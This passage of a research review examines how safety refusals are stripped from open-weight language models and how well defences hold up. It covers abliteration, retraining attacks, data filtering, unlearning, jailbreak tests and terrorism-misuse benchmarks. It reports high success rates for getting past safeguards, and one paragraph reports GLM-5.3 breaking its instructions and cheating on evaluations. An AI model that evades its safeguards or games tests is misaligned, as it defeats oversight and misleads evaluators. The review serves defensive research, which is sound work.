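The team also tested whether the defences failed only because the tampering was so strong. For two of the defences, they weakened the tampering considerably and tuned each defence to resist it. One defence then cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, which is close to complete protection. Against full-strength tampering, neither defence kept any of the three models below 0.82. Whoever holds the weights decides how hard to try, so the full-strength result is the relevant one for criminals, while the weaker test is more informative about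 careless users.

All of these defences are meant to keep refusals in place. TamperBench did not test models whose developers had kept hazardous material out of the training data. Removing the refusals from those models would expose less hazardous information.

### Larger models

A result for models of up to 8 billion parameters might not apply to the models that worry people most. Hossain and colleagues began to test this on two larger models, using 30 trials for each pairing and only one or two kinds of tampering.

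| Family | Tampering | Score at 8 billion parameters | Score of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Retraining on harmful examples | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Retraining on harmful examples | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | Retraining that borrows from jailbreaks | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

In all three comparisons, safety training was no harder to remove from larger models than from smaller ones. This agrees with the experiments of 2023 and 2024, in which researchers removed refusals from models with 70 billion parameters.

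Removing safeguards exposes more dangerous capabilities in larger models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, then tested their knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry and their skill at hacking. The difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, which they call the "safety gap", widened as the models grew. The small models in TamperBench therefore give a fair picture of how easily refusals can be removed but can't reliably show how dangerous larger models would be without them.

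Many of the newest large models also pose a technical problem because they use a "mixture of experts" design, which has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Shi and colleagues tried abliteration on one such model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters. The recipe that people had been copying since 2024 ran without an error message but had almost no effect. It removed less than a tenth as much refusal as a version adapted to the new design.

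The adapted version reduced refusals by between 41 and 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, and the researchers detected no loss of ability. The range is wide because some refusals, mostly about violence, sexual content and hate, persisted whatever they tried. All three researchers work for a company, Continuum AI, and aim partly to get models that will handle hostile code for security research, so they had a reason to want the method to work, although they report its failures in some detail.

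The old method fails without warning, which helps defenders slightly. A novice who runs an outdated removal tool on a new model may get a model that is labelled as unlocked but still refuses harmful requests. This delays the novice only until somebody adapts the tool.

There is little evidence on removing safety training from models with a trillion or more parameters. In July 2026 researchers reported that they had removed refusals about cybersecurity from Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Standard methods worked even though refusal was spread widely across the model's layers. The result covers only one subject, so it is narrower than unlocking the whole model. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, later that month, there was no public test of whether its refusals would survive tampering.

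Size alone is unlikely to stop anyone. The same experiments covered 24 open models, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites them as evidence that a model's susceptibility depends mainly on its architecture and on how its developer did the safety training. Hardware is still the greater obstacle at this scale.

Developers have that hardware, and could run such tests themselves before releasing a model. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, and went further than removing refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined group might. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It was perhaps slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight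 models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This test is better than most because it measures the altered model's ability as well as its willingness. However, the company was assessing its own product, and the comparison is with models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is little help in judging a model released today.

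### Whether newer releases are harder to unlock

If developers are getting better at safety training, each generation of models should be harder to unlock than the last. The creator of a newer form of abliteration has reported that older forms increasingly fail on recent models. In November 2026, Young tested whether newer models are harder to unlock by comparing an earlier and a later release in each of five pairs. The models in four pairs had between 22 billion and 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth were smaller.

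Young gave every model the same nominal number of attempts and the same limit on side effects, then put 972 harmful requests to each altered copy. After the older forms of abliteration, the later model in a pair kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the earlier model. After the newer form, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some recent models therefore kept many more of their refusals than their predecessors, while others were easier to unlock.

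Much of this variation may be chance. Results differed from run to run, and only one increase, the effect of the older methods on the OLMo family, stood out clearly from that noise under both of Young's statistical models. Young ran the newer form only once on each model. In Google's Gemma family, the result depended on the questions. The later model looked more resistant to the older methods because it kept refusing requests for malicious code, but it looked less resistant on the public lists of harmful requests.

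Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. The simplest method is to search answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but a model can avoid these phrases and still give no help. Young cites a comparison with human judgement on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Phrase-matching scored 0.37, the automatic judge that Young used scored 0.61, and the best judges scored about 0.81. In Young's own experiments, phrase-matching and the automatic judge agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points on a typical model. Errors of that size hardly matter when refusals fall from 95% to 1%, but they matter a lot when someone claims that a new model is ten points more robust than an old one.

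*Fool's Gold* identifies another source of confusion. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, which measurably changes the results of tampering studies, but the studies rarely state whether this mode was on.

Young's figures also measure only what remained after a fixed number of abliteration attempts. A later release that did well under those conditions might still lose its safety training to someone who made more attempts or retrained it instead. Bengio and colleagues think it is still difficult to evaluate reliably how robust safeguards are. The main difficulty is proving that a model is robust, since one successful removal is enough to prove that it is not.

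## Attempts to build open models that stay safe

Developers who want to publish weights without helping criminals have two broad options. They can make refusals so hard to remove that most people give up, or they can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model so that removing its refusals is of little use. Neither can be unbreakable, because someone with enough computing power and text can teach a model almost anything, so the realistic aim is to make doing so expensive.

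### Hardening the refusals

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's refusals survive later changes to the weights. In the most direct version, the developer retrains a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples and measures how much its refusals weaken. The developer then adjusts the original weights to make that tampering less effective, and repeats the cycle many times. If this works, retraining the final model on harmful examples weakens its refusals only slowly. Other versions scramble the model's internal signals when it reads hazardous text, so that an attacker has less to start from.

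Developers can train a model to resist only the kinds of tampering they think of, and Casper and colleagues note that each existing method trains against a narrow class. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Proud and Fram of the AI company Reflection taught three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse questions about invented film directors, and taught three more to do so while simulating abliteration. After real abliteration, the ordinary copies refused none of the questions, while the hardened ones still refused at least 89%. But the hardening made no visible difference against retraining. All six copies had lost at least four-fifths of their refusals by the first check, after eight steps.

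Different units may explain part of the gap that Casper and colleagues found between developers' claims and the several hundred steps that outside testers confirmed. Developers often count training examples, and one step usually covers a batch of them. With batches of 16, for instance, 500 steps would cover 8,000 examples. The difference in units can't explain the whole gap, because many defences failed within dozens of steps, and the specially hardened models in TamperBench failed as well.

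Even if a model were confirmed to resist several hundred steps of retraining, this would offer little protection, because anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands.

### Spoiling the answers instead

*Fool's Gold*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that people will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model's answers untrustworthy. During training, the developer simulates abliteration and rewards the altered model for answers that look complete and confident but get something essential wrong. Separate training goals keep the unaltered model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally. Ordinary users should notice very little, while someone who abliterates the model gets fluent answers with no sign of which ones would fail.

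Russinovich tested the idea on eight models, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets set in advance. In those seven, an automatic judge found a fatal flaw, one that would make the procedure fail as written, in 51% to 90% of answers. In unlocked models without the defence, the judge found fatal flaws in 2% to 45% of answers, so the defence added between 27 and 84 percentage points.

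An attacker can also weaken the protection by combining many answers to the same request. Russinovich recovered a fully correct procedure this way for two of 24 requests on one model and for 15 of 24 on another. The defence depends on the attacker having no other source of correct information. It also fails if an undefended copy of the same model is public, so it cannot protect weights already in circulation.

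A procedure that fails can still injure the person following it or their neighbours, and Russinovich accepts that a real release would need stricter control over what the false answers contain. The method does little to prevent fraud, because a scammer can read a scam letter and see whether it is any good.

### Leaving knowledge out from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long a model stays ignorant of a subject when someone tries to teach it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material closely related to biological weapons. To avoid handling hazardous information, they tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts had written about related but harmless topics.

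A program first searched every document for specialist terms and flagged those that contained enough of them. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A more lenient filter sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

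The multiple-choice questions also had a flaw, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when blind guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not clearly drop.

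O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about the excluded subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models whose only protection was added after pre-training. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not teach them the excluded subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading defence that disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous text.

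The team also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text. This had no convincing benefit, and the filtered models often scored higher afterwards. The researchers suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The model also got worse at biology, though most of that loss came from the filter.

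Two million tokens is about fifteen books' worth of text, and 0.10 million is about one book. The two teams measured different things, so these figures don't necessarily conflict with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can probably learn the phrasing of medical papers long before it can answer questions about medicine. The comparison between methods is more informative than either total, and it favours acting early, because deleting medical knowledge from the finished model increased the retraining required by less than 50% over filtering alone.

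Filtering training data does not always work. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that one attempt was ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others fail.

### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Filtering requires a developer to decide what is dangerous before training begins. But a dangerous ability may only show up in tests of the finished model, when starting again would be very expensive. Proud and Fram therefore looked for a way to delete a single ability after training. They wanted the deletion to withstand retraining and abliteration and to leave related skills intact. They tested methods on models of 67 million to 8 billion parameters, with harmless targets such as geography, film facts, and Perl programming. No method met all the requirements.

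Some knowledge was hidden rather than deleted. Two models that the researchers had trained to hide geography facts refused all 159 test questions, such as the name of Canada's capital. When another model supplied possible answers and the correct one was among them, the two models picked it 91% of the time on average, compared with 96% for the original model. This was not a better way to extract facts, since the other model's most frequent suggestion was right just as often. But it shows that a model's refusal or failure to answer is poor evidence that the knowledge has been deleted.

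Programming skill was difficult to remove cleanly. In one run that edited every layer of the model, the share of Perl problems solved fell slowly from 94% to 46%, then dropped to 11% within six steps, so the researchers had almost no chance to stop at a chosen point. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash, another programming language, before it had lost enough Perl. All five new runs failed in the same way even after the researchers added Bash to the skills the procedure was supposed to protect. Editing a single layer was gentler and stopped cleanly every time, but eight training examples then restored at least half of the lost skill.

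Rounding can also erase gentle edits, because developers often train a model with precise numbers and publish it with coarser ones to save space. In two of the Perl experiments, the effect was between 2.3 and 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models still in training. A developer who tests only the training version could therefore publish a model that retains more knowledge than the tests suggested.

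Proud and Fram also tried four ways of locating the knowledge inside the model and then editing only that part. None clearly beat untargeted editing. The researchers used small models and harmless topics and did not test filtering, so their results are not evidence against it. The results do suggest that a developer who discovers a dangerous ability late has no dependable way to remove it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

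In October 2026 Moonshot AI tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model, knew about hacking before publishing its weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to develop the model, but kept general coding. It said it did not want to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

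| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have improved on K3 by 57 percentage points, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Most of the improvement in hacking evidently came with better general coding.

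Moonshot achieved its stated aim relative to other open-weight models, because K3.1 Pro does not beat their previous best score on this test. But anyone who downloads it still gets a far better hacking tool than K3.

The result is also a weak test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. A model trained from scratch on filtered text might have shown a larger drop in hacking ability.

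### Putting the knowledge back

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the answer. A criminal with a suitable document could do the same, or connect the model to a search engine.

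O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a person could read the document, so the model adds little. That is partly right, but a novice may not understand the document, and a model can explain it. Casper and colleagues offer a better reason why a model's lack of knowledge may still matter. Human experts find better answers online than novices do, so a model without knowledge of a subject may also search badly and misjudge what it finds. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

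Retraining can also restore what the filter left out. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of training steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. Neither the time nor the money is much of an obstacle, but finding good text to train on may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless biology collection that, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000. A hazardous collection would need scarcer expertise.

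Having to obtain the excluded text and retrain on it is less of an obstacle where people share retrained models, because only the group that publishes one has to do the work. For some subjects the excluded material is also easy to find. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes how the developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers have since improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by retraining it on the missing genomes.

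### Lawful uses of the same knowledge

Vaccine researchers need virology, and network defenders need to know how attackers get in. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Its cuts presumably make K3.1 Pro somewhat worse at this.

More precise filters would reduce the damage caused by filtering. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good text. Its method removes only individual words or parts of words. When Glarou and Jaggi tried this on their largest model, retraining took about twice as much text as after ordinary filtering, but this version of the method also did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology.

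A filtered model can still read documents that users supply. This weakens filtering as a defence, but it also makes filtering more tolerable for honest users, since a virologist can give the model the relevant papers. The operator of a closed model could also connect only vetted users to a library of sensitive material, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control who gives the model which documents.

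In the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that critics fault technical safeguards for weakening useful abilities or being easy to bypass, but they consider it far too early to dismiss such safeguards. So far, there is a stronger case for being patient with filtering than with deletion after training.

### Crimes that depend on scarce knowledge

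Filtering seems to work on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it does not work on general tendencies, such as writing abusively or complying with harmful requests, because these require no special facts. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than models trained with it.

Filtering can't prevent fraud, because a convincing letter from a bank requires good prose and a rough idea of how banks write, and no developer could sell a model that lacked those. The same is largely true of threats and propaganda. Filtering could help somewhat against hacking, since some of the knowledge is specialised, but much of the skill is ordinary programming, as the scores of K3.1 Pro suggest.

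It is less clear whether filtering would work for explosives, and none of these experiments tested them. Bomb-making instructions are specific enough for a filter to find. But Casper and colleagues report that filtering is more durable when it covers a whole scientific field than when it covers a niche topic, and bomb-making is a niche topic within chemistry, a field nobody would want to remove entirely. A person who has a manual can also give it to the model. Filtering might stop a novice who has only the model, but it would do much less to stop someone who has already found instructions elsewhere.

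Efforts to keep open models safe are most promising against biological weapons, because the relevant knowledge is specialised and occupies a small part of the training text, and because good material for retraining is expensive to assemble. The evidence so far comes from harmless questions and fairly small models. Attackers would also need physical materials, and Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would work regardless of what information a model can provide.

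## Tests of what unlocked models answer

Most of the removal experiments counted refusals, and even TamperBench did not check whether the answers were right. To find out how much an unlocked model would help a criminal, testers have to measure separately whether the model complies, how much detail it gives, and whether its answers are both correct and better than what the criminal could have found with a web search.

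A program can count refusals in seconds and estimate how detailed an answer is by searching for terms that a full answer would contain. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes a specialist, often one with permission to handle such material. Figures on correctness are therefore much rarer than figures on compliance.

Orr (2026) reports a typical compliance figure in *One Pass to Break Them All*. Orr, who works for the AI security company Alice, put 110 harmful requests to five safety-trained models before and after abliteration. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98%, or 539 of 550 answers. One model refused every request before abliteration and none afterwards. Alice has a commercial interest in alarming results, but this one agrees with the academic experiments. The result does not show whether any of the 539 answers would have helped anyone.

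### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has tried to measure all three things. In July 2026 it published pilot results from its self-funded Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They ranged from small models with 7 billion parameters to the flagships of several large developers. Two were unlocked models made by third parties and posted on public download sites.

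The testers drew up a list of about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in the pilot. They asked each question once, in English, without a jailbreak, a follow-up or a second attempt after a refusal. They varied the reason they gave for asking, stating an openly harmful purpose, citing research or giving no reason. They graded nearly 2,500 answers, roughly 90 per model.

Tech Against Terrorism's announcement of the results, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reports that the two unlocked models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal and then supplied the content. A test that detects refusals by matching phrases would probably count many of these as refusals and make a model look safer than it is.

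Claiming a research purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request stayed the same. Those averages appear to include the two unlocked models, which would have answered almost regardless of the reason given. Without them, the figures would be nearer 11% and 38%. Someone willing to lie about their purpose therefore gets an answer from an ordinary model more than a third of the time, so the practical advantage of an unlocked model is smaller than a comparison using openly malicious requests suggests.

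Refusals also depended heavily on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning attacks with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the questions they expected. Unlocking a model therefore makes the most difference for explosives, and much less for subjects on which ordinary models already answer.

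Both open and closed models ranked among the safest. Anthropic's Claude was in this group, as was Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese developer MiniMax's model ranked close behind. The two unlocked models ranked lowest, together with two from the French company Mistral. But the ranking describes the models as their developers released them, and anyone with Falcon3's weights can try to remove the refusals that put it among the safest.

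Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because the questions were simple. That is a reasonable claim about how often the models comply, since follow-up questions and jailbreaks would probably have produced more answers. It is less clearly true of how useful the answers are, because nobody in the pilot tried to use them.

### The comparison with a web search

People who doubt that language models help terrorists often object that the same information is already online. To test this, the benchmark's team had an AI agent run web searches equivalent to each request. It collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time, then graded how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, the team also thought it necessary to check accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift.

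Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons or explosives that went beyond the public information the search had found. Nine of them gave at least one answer that the graders considered technically accurate and detailed enough to act on, including instructions for making explosives.

These are the most worrying results in the pilot and the hardest to interpret. A model that beat the search once counts the same as one that beat it every time, so the count is good evidence that such answers exist but little help in estimating how often a user would get one.

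Overall, about a third of answers gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since 57% of answers were refusals, about three-quarters of the rest must have done so. That seems very high for a list that includes knives and basic planning, where much of the useful advice is common knowledge. The bar for "usable" may have been low, or the searches may not have been thorough. Twelve models never gave more help than the search on the weapons and explosives questions, so any such help from them must have been on other subjects, such as planning and avoiding detection.

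The search is also only one possible baseline. Someone who already has a printed manual, or who can use an ordinary model by claiming to be a researcher, gains less from an unlocked model than someone who starts with a search engine. An AI agent that searches competently may well find more than a frightened teenager would. If so, the pilot understates the help a novice gets, because people who search poorly gain more from an unlocked model.

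Tech Against Terrorism graded the answers itself. In its announcement, it does not report how often its graders agreed or who checked the chemistry. It also withholds the dangerous answers, which is sensible but prevents other specialists from using the announcement to check the grades. It gives only compliance rates for the two unlocked models, so their near-perfect compliance is not evidence that their answers were better than what a search would find.

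### The larger run in October

In October 2026 the organisation shared results for more than 130 models with the press. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the researchers sent the models hundreds of requests, some of which opened by plainly stating terrorist intent. Three in five models failed, either by giving at least one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or by scoring below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark overall.

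That rule is strict, and a model is more likely to fail it the more questions it is asked. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to one in every 100 mass-casualty requests, at random. The chance of at least one complete answer is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 requests, and about 95% after 300. A strict rule makes sense for subjects where one good answer could do great harm. But "three in five models failed" counts models that gave at least one complete answer, not the share of requests they answered, so it can't be compared with the pilot's finding about a third of answers.

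The strictness of the rule hardly matters for unlocked models, because all of them failed, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after abliteration. The altered model gave detailed answers about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation that the original had refused to give. Meta replied that it evaluates its models for safety and that its policies forbid harmful uses, but this does not address what happens after somebody removes the refusals.

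Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and its fall from 97 to 3 mostly confirms what the removal experiments had already found. The Express Tribune's summary gives no figures for how often the answers were correct or how they compared with web searches. A model this small may give usable detailed answers about financing, but its detailed answers about chemistry are more likely to be wrong because small models know less.

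### Bigger models know more

The Safety Gap study measured the effect of model size. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI, wanted to know how well models could give accurate, practical help with dangerous requests. They combined two measurements that were safer than the direct method, which is to ask realistic questions and compare the answers with an expert's. They knew of no such direct test, and publishing one could be dangerous.

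The researchers first measured compliance on 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, which another language model had written. Then they measured knowledge with nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions from related fields. They multiplied the compliance rate by the share of correct answers to estimate what they call "effective dangerous capabilities".

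On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% for the model with 1 billion parameters to about 85% for the one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards did not change accuracy much at any size, but it raised compliance from usually below 5% in the original models to as much as 95% in the altered ones.

At 5% compliance, the largest model scores 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. At 95% compliance, it scores about 0.81, and the smallest model scores about 0.52. These illustrative figures use the ends of the reported ranges, not each model's measured score, but they show the same pattern the researchers found. While the refusals were in place, most models looked almost equally harmless because low compliance hid the growth in knowledge. Testing only the original version of an open-weight model will miss that growth.

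Comparing those two scores directly understates the difference between small and large models. Random guessing gets a quarter of multiple-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing and complied with 95% of requests would score about 0.24. The largest model's score is about twice as far above that baseline as the smallest model's.

But a model can score high on this scale and still be unable to write instructions that work, because picking the right option from four is much easier than writing a long procedure without a mistake. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones. They also studied only two families of models, both with fairly basic safeguards. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the trend than for how dangerous a model of any particular size is.

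### What a model loses when somebody unlocks it

Some methods of tampering damage a model more than others. Dombrowski and colleagues also asked their models 100 harmless trivia questions that called for written answers, and had another model grade the replies. Retraining typically lowered the quality of the answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Abliteration made almost no difference. Retraining had not noticeably lowered the models' multiple-choice scores, so a model can keep its knowledge and still become worse at expressing it.

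In more recent measurements of abliteration, the average loss of ability is also small. Across Young's 42 main altered models, the mean change in ability ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. The models whose predictions had moved furthest from the original's tended to lose more. No more than 0.6% of any of these models' answers were nonsensical. A loss of four points would not matter to a fraudster, and even for a difficult subject it matters less than the choice of original model.

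Young also cut off every answer at 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. About two-thirds of the answers that were not refusals reached that limit. An experiment like this can show that a model began to comply, but not whether it would have finished a long set of instructions or kept them consistent.

Average scores can also hide changes in how a model expresses itself. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested two families of models on decisions that had nothing to do with crime. The original models refused none of the 10,800 decisions, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. Even so, the altered models became more optimistic, gave longer justifications and used fewer words that express uncertainty. They also expressed more confidence in one family but less in the other.

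The loss of cautious wording could matter a good deal to a would-be bomber, because a phrase such as "I am not sure about this step" is one of the few warnings a novice gets. An altered model may leave it out even though its answers are no more accurate than before. The experiment did not involve dangerous instructions, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings. The confident tone would also harm the user more often than it helped, since it does not make the instructions correct.

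### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous retraining could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats while letting it browse the web. They separately trained it on hacking competitions.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even this version did not reach the level that OpenAI calls "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking. The company also ran its biology tests on other open-weight models. On most of these tests, at least one other model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the marginal risk looked small.

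That result is now out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025.

### Jailbreaks and detail in GLM-5.2

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, measuring compliance and detail separately. For hacking, it gave each model 30 openly malicious requests, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. It measured detail as the share of relevant keywords that appeared in the answer.

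GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious hacking requests even with the jailbreak. When it did respond to a jailbreak, its answers often contained fewer relevant details than its answers to the plain request. The same happened on a separate set of sensitive biology questions. A jailbreak surrounds the request with other instructions, which may lead the model away from the subject. An experiment that counts only compliance could record a jailbreak as successful even when the user got fewer relevant details than the plain request would have produced.

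Someone using an unlocked model does not need to disguise the request this way, so a finding about jailbreaks does not carry over to abliteration. CAISI did not test an unlocked version of GLM-5.2. Its results cover only what people can get by changing the wording, so it describes them as a lower bound.

In the biology test, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models, but it complied less often than other Chinese models. The American models were closed products tested with their filters on, while GLM-5.2 was an open model tested without filters. The comparison reflects what users would encounter in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of safety training. The test also did not grade the accuracy of the answers.

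GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), although it had seemed fairly cautious with the malicious requests. Each task could run to 300 messages. The tasks had no stated criminal purpose, and legitimate security researchers do the same work. Unlocking the model would add almost nothing for this kind of hacking, because there were no refusals to remove.

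*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to publish. The model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or attack networks. Tests of an open-weight model's hacking ability are therefore quite informative about unlocked copies, even when the tested model still has its safeguards. In biology, such tests can understate what an unlocked copy could do, because a model that still refuses some questions may be able to answer them.

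### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained it to find vulnerabilities. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at building exploits.

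On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. They also judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, much like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

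*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about the study, gives the main scores. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3's lead over GLM-5.2 on the 100 tasks also rests on only a handful of successes, but its success rate of about 12% on the Chrome tasks is harder to dismiss.

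The study also included a more realistic trial. Vonk reports that one researcher left GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researcher was a professional who knew what to look for, so the trial is good evidence of what the model can do for an expert but weaker evidence of what it would do for a novice.

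Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had chosen to keep a similar model closed, so it has a clear interest in this conclusion. Fasano and colleagues point out that the same abilities help defenders, and they cite a separate CAISI assessment of 17 September that called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. That government assessment makes the finding about ability more credible, but the comparison of safeguards depends more on Anthropic's own choice of techniques.

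The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found a problem that affects many automatic tests. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model succeeded at multi-stage attacks, but broke its instructions in some evaluations and reached some correct answers by cheating. A test that marks only the final answer would give the model credit for those answers. Such cheating may inflate a score without making the model more useful against a real target, although a model that ignores rules to reach its goal is not reassuring either.

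### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI based its estimate of a four- to seven-month gap in hacking ability on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The longer test was an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this test than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking.

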